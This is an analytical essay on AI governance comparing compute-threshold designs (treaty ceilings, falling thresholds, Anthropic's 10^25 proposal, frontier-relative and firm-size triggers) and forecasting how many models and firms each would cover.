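The best-known proposals for a falling threshold would ban training runs above it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay for TIME called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs because he expected that anyone who built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would cause human extinction. Governments would cap the compute anyone could use to train a system, with no exemption for armies or governments, and lower the cap over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Yudkowsky didn't give a starting number or a formula.

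Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. The treaty would cap post-training at 10^23 operations, so that nobody could keep improving an existing large model in small stages. Governments would have to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before the runs began. A technical body set up under the agreement could change these figures.

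The ceiling is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. At g = 3, a twentyfold reduction in the compute needed for the same performance takes 2.7 years, almost exactly the time between GPT-4's release and the draft treaty. By this rough calculation, the treaty would have let developers train a new model about as good as GPT-4 but nothing much better. If the technical body left the ceiling unchanged, developers could train a model with three times as much effective compute a year later, and nine times as much the year after.

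Other limits would have to fall along with the threshold. The draft requires monitoring for clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. At the usual 40% of nominal speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring is unlikely to be used to exceed the ceiling. After three years at g = 3, the capability that once took 10^24 operations takes 3.7 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips can produce it in about ten weeks.

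*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, takes a broadly similar approach. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It proposes licensing, compute limits that fall as algorithms improve, and bans on particular kinds of system, such as AIs that improve other AIs.

A ceiling cannot do this alone. If it started at MIRI's 10^24 operations and fell at g = 3, it would reach 3 × 10^14 after twenty years, which a single H100 can perform in less than a second. Efficiency could hardly improve that much, because methods would reach their limits first. But even at g = 1.5, the ceiling would fall to 3 × 10^20, about nine days of computing on one H100, and no inspector could enforce that. A ceiling may also raise g, because developers who cannot use more compute can only build better models by improving their methods, so their researchers will concentrate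 on that.

For this reason the treaty would also track AI chips and prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. If the research ban succeeded, g would be close to 1 and the ceiling would rarely have to move. If the ban failed, lowering the ceiling would gain some years at most. Nobody has tried to enforce such a ban on research that a few people can do with ordinary computers, and the ban seems more doubtful than the compute limits.

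### Thresholds that trigger reports

The same formula can also determine who must report to a regulator, where mistakes do much less harm than they do in a ceiling on training compute. If the threshold is 32 times too low, a reporting rule makes some harmless projects file forms and perhaps run some tests. A ceiling would prohibit those projects, including medical and scientific models that nobody considers dangerous. If the threshold is 32 times too high, a reporting rule leaves the government uninformed about some capable models, though it may still discover them in other ways. A ceiling would allow the training it is meant to prevent.

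People who favor ceilings mostly accept the first kind of error to avoid the second, which they think could kill everyone. People who think the danger is smaller or further off will weigh the two errors differently. The uncertainty about g is tolerable for a reporting rule with a floor and regular corrections, but it is a serious weakness for a ceiling because an error in either direction does great harm.

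One variant for reporting would leave the number in the law unchanged and adjust each developer's compute for the efficiency of its methods. After the 2023 executive order, some people suggested using 10^26 operations with ordinary methods as the baseline. A firm would have to report if it exceeded that amount, or if better methods let it reach the same ability with less compute. A developer whose methods were four times as efficient as the baseline would multiply its compute by four, so a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and require a report.

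A threshold adjusted for each developer's efficiency is fairer than a general cut, since a university group using old methods would not have to report because a leading laboratory had found better ones. But the regulator would need an efficiency figure for every developer, and only the developer could supply it. The regulator would also have to revise the baseline regularly as advanced methods became ordinary. The rule would lose much of the appeal of compute, which is a number that outsiders can check. For a simple reporting duty, the extra precision is probably not worth having. A general cut with a margin for error would catch nearly all the same models, though some developers would have to file unnecessary forms.

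### Anthropic's step down to 10^25

The current American dispute is about a single reduction in the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Its framework does not require the threshold to keep falling. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with no instruction to raise or lower them. The framework adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

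Whether this cut is large depends on the starting date. Counting from the executive order of October 2023, a tenfold reduction by June 2026 corresponds to g = 2.4, which is slower than most estimates of progress. A threshold that began falling with the order would have reached 5.6 × 10^24 by then at g = 3, or 9 × 10^23 at g = 6. But California adopted the same number in September 2025. Counting from that date, efficiency gains would justify a threshold between 3 and 5 × 10^25, and Anthropic's number is lower than that. The order and the California law were presumably both meant to cover the most advanced models of their own time, so neither date is clearly the right one.

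In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the compute threshold in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the costs would also fall on smaller firms and independent developers, which could absorb them less easily than large companies. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

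Neither report mentions a condition on firm size, and the objection largely depends on whether there is one. Anthropic's framework has one. It covers a firm only if the firm exceeds 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could spend $100 million on a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations and remain exempt, as long as its research spending stayed below $1 billion.

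The draft bill probably contains the same gate. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes it similarly. A gate would also fit Anthropic's earlier endorsement of SB 53, which praised that bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies. But Cimino conceded that the draft's language on preemption, the part that overrides state laws, needed changes to match the framework's intentions, so the wording of the gate could differ too.

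If the gate is there, Sacks is wrong about start-ups and independent developers in general. He has a better case about somewhat larger firms, partly because he said "eventually". A run of 10^25 operations costs about $20 million at current rental prices. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and rental prices fall accordingly, it will cost about $6 million in three years, which any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford. The compute condition would then exclude few of these companies, and the money conditions would almost entirely determine which ones the law covers. "AI-derived revenue" could also grow to include much of an ordinary software company's sales as AI becomes part of its products. The law might well come to cover established software firms that train their own models, though these are still far from most of Silicon Valley.

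The objection is sound if the gate is missing or much weaker, because a well-funded start-up can already pay for 10^25 operations. The framework requires far more than a notification. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security program and certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework. Much of this costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one.

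The hundredfold gap is weaker evidence than it looks that Anthropic chose the lower threshold to burden competitors. The gap fairly describes the largest training runs, but Kaplan disclosed four days later that many Claude models were below 10^26. Those models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they were above it at all, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 would not cover them. The lower threshold would therefore extend the rules to more of Anthropic's own models, which counts against the suspicion, although Anthropic can certainly afford compliance better than most of its competitors.

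Advocates of stricter rules criticized the same bill as too weak. Much of their criticism concerned a different threshold, which is how much harm a model must be at risk of causing before the government can block it. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California law calls catastrophic. Cimino was referring to this standard when he wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", and he did not offer to change the compute number.

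Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft bill "remarkably rigid". Under the bill, the Department of Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and stronger rules would have to come from Congress because the bill would override many state laws. If the compute threshold is equally rigid and the bill omits the framework's yearly review, 10^25 would be another fixed threshold. At g = 3, efficiency gains would cancel the tenfold cut in 2.1 years.

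## Thresholds tied to the largest training runs or to the size of the firm

A threshold that falls over time covers more developers every year, which gives regulators more to supervise. People who want regulators to spend their limited time on the leading laboratories prefer a rule that covers few developers, such as a threshold that rises with the largest training runs or a law that applies only to firms above a certain size.

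### A threshold that follows the record

A frontier-relative threshold uses the formula

T(t) = R(t) / k

The threshold is R(t)/k, where R(t) is the compute of the largest training run up to time t and k sets how far the threshold is below that record. With k = 10 and a record of 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the record grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so the law covers developers up to about 20 months behind the leader in compute.

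The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea. Its definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, although the 10^25 FLOP threshold used as a proxy for such capabilities is fixed.

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that a compute threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One option they give is to set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, because Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that a threshold of this kind would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year.

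The following figures are illustrative, not a forecast. They start from a largest training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and assume that the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year. The last column also assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year.

| Year | Largest run | Relative threshold (k = 10) | Fixed threshold | Compute needed to match the year-0 record |
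|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The relative threshold starts stricter than the fixed one, but rises above it after six months and is 32 times as high by the third year. A developer could then train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, six times today's record, and have no duties. Accounting for better methods as well, that model would have about 160 times the effective compute of today's largest.

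Both rules eventually stop covering new models that match the year-0 record. The fixed threshold stops covering them after about 18 months. The relative threshold stops after 11, because it rises while the compute needed to match the record falls. Setting k at 100 would extend this to 22 months, but the threshold would then start at 5 × 10^24 operations and the law would cover many more models.

### Finding out what the record is

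A relative threshold makes every developer's duties depend on how much compute somebody else has used, which the leading American firms seldom publish, whereas a fixed threshold requires a developer to know only its own compute. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pretraining from the resources it takes. But that gives regulators only a rough idea of who is building something large, not the exact compute used in the largest training run.

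Erben and colleagues suggest checking a developer's reported compute by asking for two estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the parameters and training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Under a fixed threshold, an error of that size matters only to firms near the threshold. If the threshold is tied to the largest training run, the same error in that run's reported compute changes the threshold for every firm. Cloud companies could supply better data, but about three-quarters of the world's data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

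The law would also have to say whether to count foreign runs and runs for models that are never released. If the regulator leaves out secret or foreign runs, the threshold will be lower than the true frontier implies, which is the safer mistake. Relying on outside estimates could set the threshold too high, since Kaplan says public figures for Claude models have usually been too high.

Publishing the threshold also reveals how much compute the largest training run used. If k is publicly known to be 10 and the regulator announces a threshold of 2 × 10^26 operations, anyone can work out that someone has used 2 × 10^27 on one run. The regulator could round the number, but a leading laboratory would still have reason to time its disclosures with the threshold in mind. Erben and colleagues list this among the drawbacks, along with uncertainty for developers and the failure to account for better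 algorithms. They prefer a permanent expert body that adjusts the threshold by judgment.

### When a record run appears, and when none does

Suppose the record jumps from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations. The threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 operations is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed. The law could keep existing models covered by applying the threshold in force when their training began. But then an equally capable model that starts training a week later would be exempt.

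Kumar and Manning describe a version that runs quarterly. If the training-compute record at the end of one quarter set the threshold for the next, developers would at least know the threshold when the quarter began. The uncertainty seems a fairly mild problem anyway, because an unexpected rise in the threshold can only exempt developers.

A more serious problem is that one unusual run can set the threshold for the whole industry. A firm might use 2 × 10^27 operations badly and get a mediocre model, but its run would exempt better models trained by its competitors, and perhaps by the firm itself. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run, or on the median of the five leading firms' largest runs, would make this less likely.

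The record for training compute may also stop rising. In the example, the largest run costs about $1 billion in year 0 at current rental prices. The largest run in year 3 costs about $20 billion, even if chips keep improving by 49% a year and rental prices fall to match. If firms decide not to pay that much, the threshold stops rising and weakens as methods improve, just as a fixed threshold does.

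The result is worse if the leaders begin to use less compute per model, because a threshold tied to the largest run to date would not fall with them. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. With Grok 4 as the record, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and any Claude model that took "considerably less" than 10^26 might fall below it. If the true record is nearer 10^27, as EconoTimes' figure for the leading models implies, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the year's Claude models would be exempt from a rule meant to cover frontier models. Using the largest run of the past 12 months would let the threshold come down again, but it would not help while even one firm kept training very large models.

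Reinforcement learning could make the largest training run less likely to produce the most capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and it improved capabilities more per operation than pretraining did. If that continued at larger scales, the firm that did the most pretraining could have the largest training run while a competitor had a more capable model trained with a fraction of the compute.

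Erben and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that post-training that uses little compute had broken the link between compute and capability. They also assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they called the measurements highly uncertain. Efficiency is now estimated to grow three- to sixfold a year, while training compute grows roughly fivefold, so that assumption may no longer hold.

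### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Regulators can apply a threshold based on the size of the firm without knowing how much compute the largest training run used. In most of the American laws and bills, including SB 53, this threshold applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only reduce the number of firms covered.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose using the size of the firm as the trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative. A legislature could instead count compute spending alone, or require high spending on both R&D and compute. It could also cover the whole firm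 once the firm has trained a single model above 10^26 operations, which they consider a sensible intermediate step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is getting harder to define. When a failed run restarts from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the wasted operations count. A model may keep learning after release. A developer may also use a model above the threshold to find a better network design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer each of these questions, but expect states to answer them differently, so that the same model might be covered in one state and not in another.

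A rule about models must also define what counts as a new model, since firms constantly adjust and combine the ones they have. A rule about firms can require regular reports on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything the firm is training, storing or running. Anthropic's disclosure, which came 17 months after the paper, is probably the best evidence for this part of the proposal. A rule triggered by the company's spending would cover all of its models, including those below SB 53's threshold.

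Some dangers also aren't tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology working with a much weaker model that has it. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail. A drug manufacturer's actions, by contrast, rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships.

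Later proposals go further in this direction. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all the compute they use and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide it between research, safety work and customers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Both proposals can apply only to firms, and the second still needs a definition of a frontier developer.

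### Choosing what to measure

Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with danger. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, however capable its models are. Research spending is a more relevant measure, but the law would have to separate general-purpose AI from other research. A carmaker that spends $1.5 billion a year on self-driving software would probably fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, which requires the aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks.

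A firm's total compute is a closer measure still. But the law should count the chips a firm uses rather than the chips it owns, because a cloud company may rent out nearly all of its chips, and a laboratory may own none of the chips it uses. The law would also need to convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents.

Michigan's H.B. 4668, which was still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks these thresholds may be aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training reportedly cost only $6 million but followed a much more expensive research program. The combination is useful because it can cover a large developer even if its final training run was cheap.

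At $2.95 per H100-hour, $1 billion pays for about 4.9 × 10^26 operations. A firm that spent slightly less, all of it on one training run, could use nearly five times the American threshold of 10^26 operations and still be exempt under a billion-dollar spending threshold. Real firms also pay for salaries and experiments, so few would come close to that, but a legislature that wanted to be sure of covering such a run could keep 10^26 operations as an alternative trigger.

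### Small firms with dangerous models and large firms with harmless ones

The most obvious way for a firm to avoid a spending threshold is to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. Few firms can claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt would also be easy to notice. This answer seems good for established American firms, but weaker for a foreign developer whose accounts an American regulator cannot inspect.

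Thresholds based on firm size can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advises against generic thresholds based on the developer. It cites DeepSeek as evidence that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by ordinary measures such as the number of employees, while the same measures might cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

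Their warning is about customary measures chosen without regard to how the AI industry works, so it applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of AI research spending. California still adopted a general revenue condition three months later. Because SB 53 also requires that the firm has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, an insurer with $50 billion in revenue and a few small models has no duties under it. Combining the conditions spares large firms with harmless models, but it also makes it easier for a dangerous model to go unregulated, since either its training compute or its developer's revenue can now be too low.

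Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a firm-based trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is probably right about which companies lead, but it is less convincing about the dollar amount used to identify them. If efficiency triples every year and chips improve by 49%, the effective compute a dollar buys grows about 4.5-fold each year. After three years, a firm spending just under $1 billion could do what would cost almost $90 billion today. What exempt firms can build therefore grows faster under a fixed dollar threshold than under a fixed compute threshold.

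### When a dangerous ability becomes common

Both designs focus on the leading developers, so a dangerous ability drops out of coverage as others acquire it. A threshold tied to the largest training runs rises above the compute used to train models with that ability, and a threshold tied to firm size misses smaller firms that learn to build them. Kumar and Manning caution that a relative threshold suits risks that depend on how a model compares with the frontier. The danger from a model that can help a novice make a pathogen depends on what the model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models.

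Supporters reply, in line with Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument, that governments will by then have learned of the dangers from the leading firms' tests and had time to prepare. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to deal with the spread of abilities mainly by other means and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. Lowering it could also bring many old models under the rules.

The 11 months in the example may be enough to fix software but are little time to prepare for a biological threat. Knowing about an ability also does not ensure that anyone guards against it. A later developer whose model is below the threshold could release it without the tests or safeguards that the law required of the first developer.

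Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a different use for such a delay. Companies would be allowed to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would give people time to study each model before relying on it for that work. The developer would remain under the rules throughout, whereas under a relative threshold followers leave the rules altogether at about the same point.

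Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a firm-based rule may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They argue that the leading firms would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk, such as sophisticated deception during training, would appear there first. For developers that trail the leading firms, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". A second gate might work while only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous abilities, but probably not for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models. Governments would have to begin this work while only a few firms had the dangerous abilities.

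## How many models and firms each design covers

Advocates of a rising threshold or a revenue condition assume that a fixed threshold will soon cover more developers than a regulator can handle. Nobody has a complete count of the models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so the size of this problem has to be estimated.

### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to mid-2025.

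| Developer | Country | Models on the list | Largest with a compute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | US | 2 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 |
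| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 |

American firms trained 26 of the 33 models, and Chinese firms trained four. Mistral is the only European developer on the list, and a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have exempted both of its models. That may be partly why France wanted the European threshold raised.

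Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have training-compute estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. The list predates Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

Epoch AI found the models by reviewing the releases of firms known to own enough chips, then searching public leaderboards for models that scored as well as the weakest one known to be above 10^25. Video generators have no standard tests, so it compared users' preferences. It also found 22 models that it thinks were below 10^25 but that may have been above it. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been well above 33, even without counting unannounced models.

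### Why the counts are partly guesses

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative estimates have no number. Epoch AI includes o1, for instance, because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as good as GPT-4o.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. It tested the method by hiding the known figures one at a time and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the European threshold, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

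The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because better training methods let them score higher with the same compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to use test scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that public estimates of training compute can be unreliable. Kaplan wrote that those for Claude models had typically been too high, and one outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, has already revised his figures. In backslashN's thread, Nesov explained that he had assumed the Opus 4 family used 650 billion parameters per token and 120 training tokens per parameter. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that is 3.0 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 operations. His estimate has therefore fallen from three times the American threshold to below it.

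Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is speculative, with a likely range that extends down to 5 × 10^25 operations. If training took fewer than 10^26, Grok-3 was the only model on the list above the American threshold.

Some errors make the count too low. Estimates based on parameters and pretraining tokens leave out compute used for reinforcement learning, which the American state laws include. Lists of released models also miss those that firms use only internally. But for the leading firms' public models, overestimates now seem the greater risk.

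### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025. Using Epoch AI's records of past models, they projected how much compute the world would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of earlier years. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

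They also found that each year would add more models above a fixed threshold than the year before. As the largest training runs grow, smaller ones grow too, so a threshold that only the largest runs once passed is later passed by many others. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute rises as runs grow, so their median for that design stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

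A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast with six inputs, including spending on the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. It counts only "notable" models, meaning those that are widely cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or the best of their kind.

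| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that firms finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending, with only one or two developers still investing at that level. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI originally assumed more spending in the median and aggressive scenarios but lowered it because the training runs would together have needed an implausible amount of electricity.

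The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median grows by the same factor each year, from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 at the start of 2030, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. Both forecasts extend the same historical data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Epoch AI's and Kumar and Manning's forecasts differ more on the frontier-relative threshold. Epoch AI's median implies about seven new models near the largest training run in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure, and its scenarios for 2030 range from three to 56 models. The number of models covered stays steady only if the number of firms competing at the frontier does. For example, if 50 developers had similar budgets, the threshold would cover them all, however fast it rose.

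### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's list includes about four models released in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. If developers had kept releasing two a month, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028. That is slightly above the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for 10^25, so the total could reach the lower part of the interval without releases speeding up. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months, which suggests that the pace has increased.

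The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks less accurate. Epoch AI expected about ten models above that threshold by the start of 2026. By July 2025, the publicly known candidates were Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. GPT-5, released in August, apparently used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although heavy reinforcement learning could have taken GPT-5's total over the threshold.

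For 2026, Nesov guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded the American threshold of 10^26, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 did not. If so, one of the most active developers released more models below the threshold than above it. The median projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 therefore looks too high, and the conservative projection of ten may be closer. OpenAI, Google and xAI would have to publish their training-compute figures to settle the count.

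Both forecasts estimate the size of other training runs from the size of the largest ones. Anthropic's models did not fit this pattern, because the firm often chose runs far smaller than it could afford. If other firms do the same, fixed thresholds will cover fewer models than expected, but this will not mean that fewer capable models exist.

### From models to firms

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so a new model above the threshold often comes from a firm that the law already covers. The number of firms covered depends heavily on where the threshold is. In mid-2025, 12 developers had a model at or above 10^25 operations, but only eight had one above 2 × 10^25. Five had one at or above 4.6 × 10^25, a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, and at most two were known to have passed 10^26.

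Some duties apply to each model and others to each firm. California requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that these reports cover the model's abilities, intended uses and limitations, and the results of risk assessments. A firm with eight models in Epoch AI's count would write eight reports, and probably more, because Epoch counts a base model and the versions later trained from it as one. One safety framework can cover all of a large developer's models.

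A revenue condition of $500 million would remove only three of the 12 developers from the list. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu had far less revenue than that when they trained the models in question. The other nine clearly exceed $500 million, at least if their affiliates' revenue is counted. They include Aramco, an oil company with one model barely above the European threshold. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposes, would probably exempt Aramco too. In California, the three start-ups would still have the lighter duties.

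More firms could join the list quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to serve customers or recommend advertisements, and few of its owners want to train a frontier model, though the chips could be used for that. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and if they end up with most of it, other firms will have less to train with.

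### Five designs from 2026 to 2030

No published forecast compares all five designs, but a simple calculation shows roughly how they diverge. It assumes the following:

- The largest training run takes 10^27 operations in 2026, the figure that Sacks associates with leading models in EconoTimes' report, and grows fourfold a year.
- Developers release 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, in line with Kumar and Manning's median, and 15 more for each further factor of ten below it.
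- Five firms train the models in the top factor of ten, and each further factor of ten adds ten firms. This roughly matches Epoch AI's list for mid-2025, which has five developers within a factor of ten of Grok-3 and 12 within a factor of 46.
- The ratchet starts at 10^26 in 2026 and falls threefold a year, to 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030.
- The revenue condition keeps all five leading firms and four-sevenths of the others, as it would have on Epoch AI's list.

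If R is the compute used in the largest training run and T is the threshold, the threshold covers 15 × log10(R/T) new models in a year and 5 + 10 × (log10(R/T) − 1) firms. For a fixed threshold of 10^26 in 2028, R/T is 160 and its logarithm is 2.2, so the threshold covers 33 new models and 17 firms.

The formula probably misses many obscure models far below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations but considered only 156 of them notable, and it warned that the total at that level could easily be four times its projections. The table therefore adds a second figure, four times the first, for any threshold that is less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest run.

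| Design | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static 10^25 | 30 models, 15 firms | 48–190 models, 27–110 firms | 66–260 models, 39–160 firms |
| Static 10^26 | 15 models, 5 firms | 33 models, 17 firms | 51–200 models, 29–120 firms |
| Ratchet from 10^26 | 15 models, 5 firms | 47–190 models, 27–110 firms | 80–320 models, 48–190 firms |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 15 models, 5 firms | 15 models, 5 firms | 15 models, 5 firms |
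| Static 10^26 and $500 million revenue | 15 models, 5 firms | 25 models, 12 firms | 36 models, 19 firms |

These illustrative figures cover new models in a single year and are calculated from the assumptions above. The row with the revenue condition has no higher figures because obscure models come mostly from small developers, which the condition would exempt. If the law follows California's, the condition applies only to the heavier duties.

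The table's method gives a total of 72 new models above 10^26 for 2026 to 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's interval. It gives 114 by the start of 2030, about half of Epoch AI's median, so the lower figures in the table may well be too low. The lower figures for 2026 may be too high, because many Claude models fell below 10^26.

In 2026, four of the five designs cover the same models, because a tenth of the largest run happens to equal the American threshold and all five leading firms have more than $500 million in revenue. By 2030, the number of firms covered ranges from five to at least 48, depending on the design.

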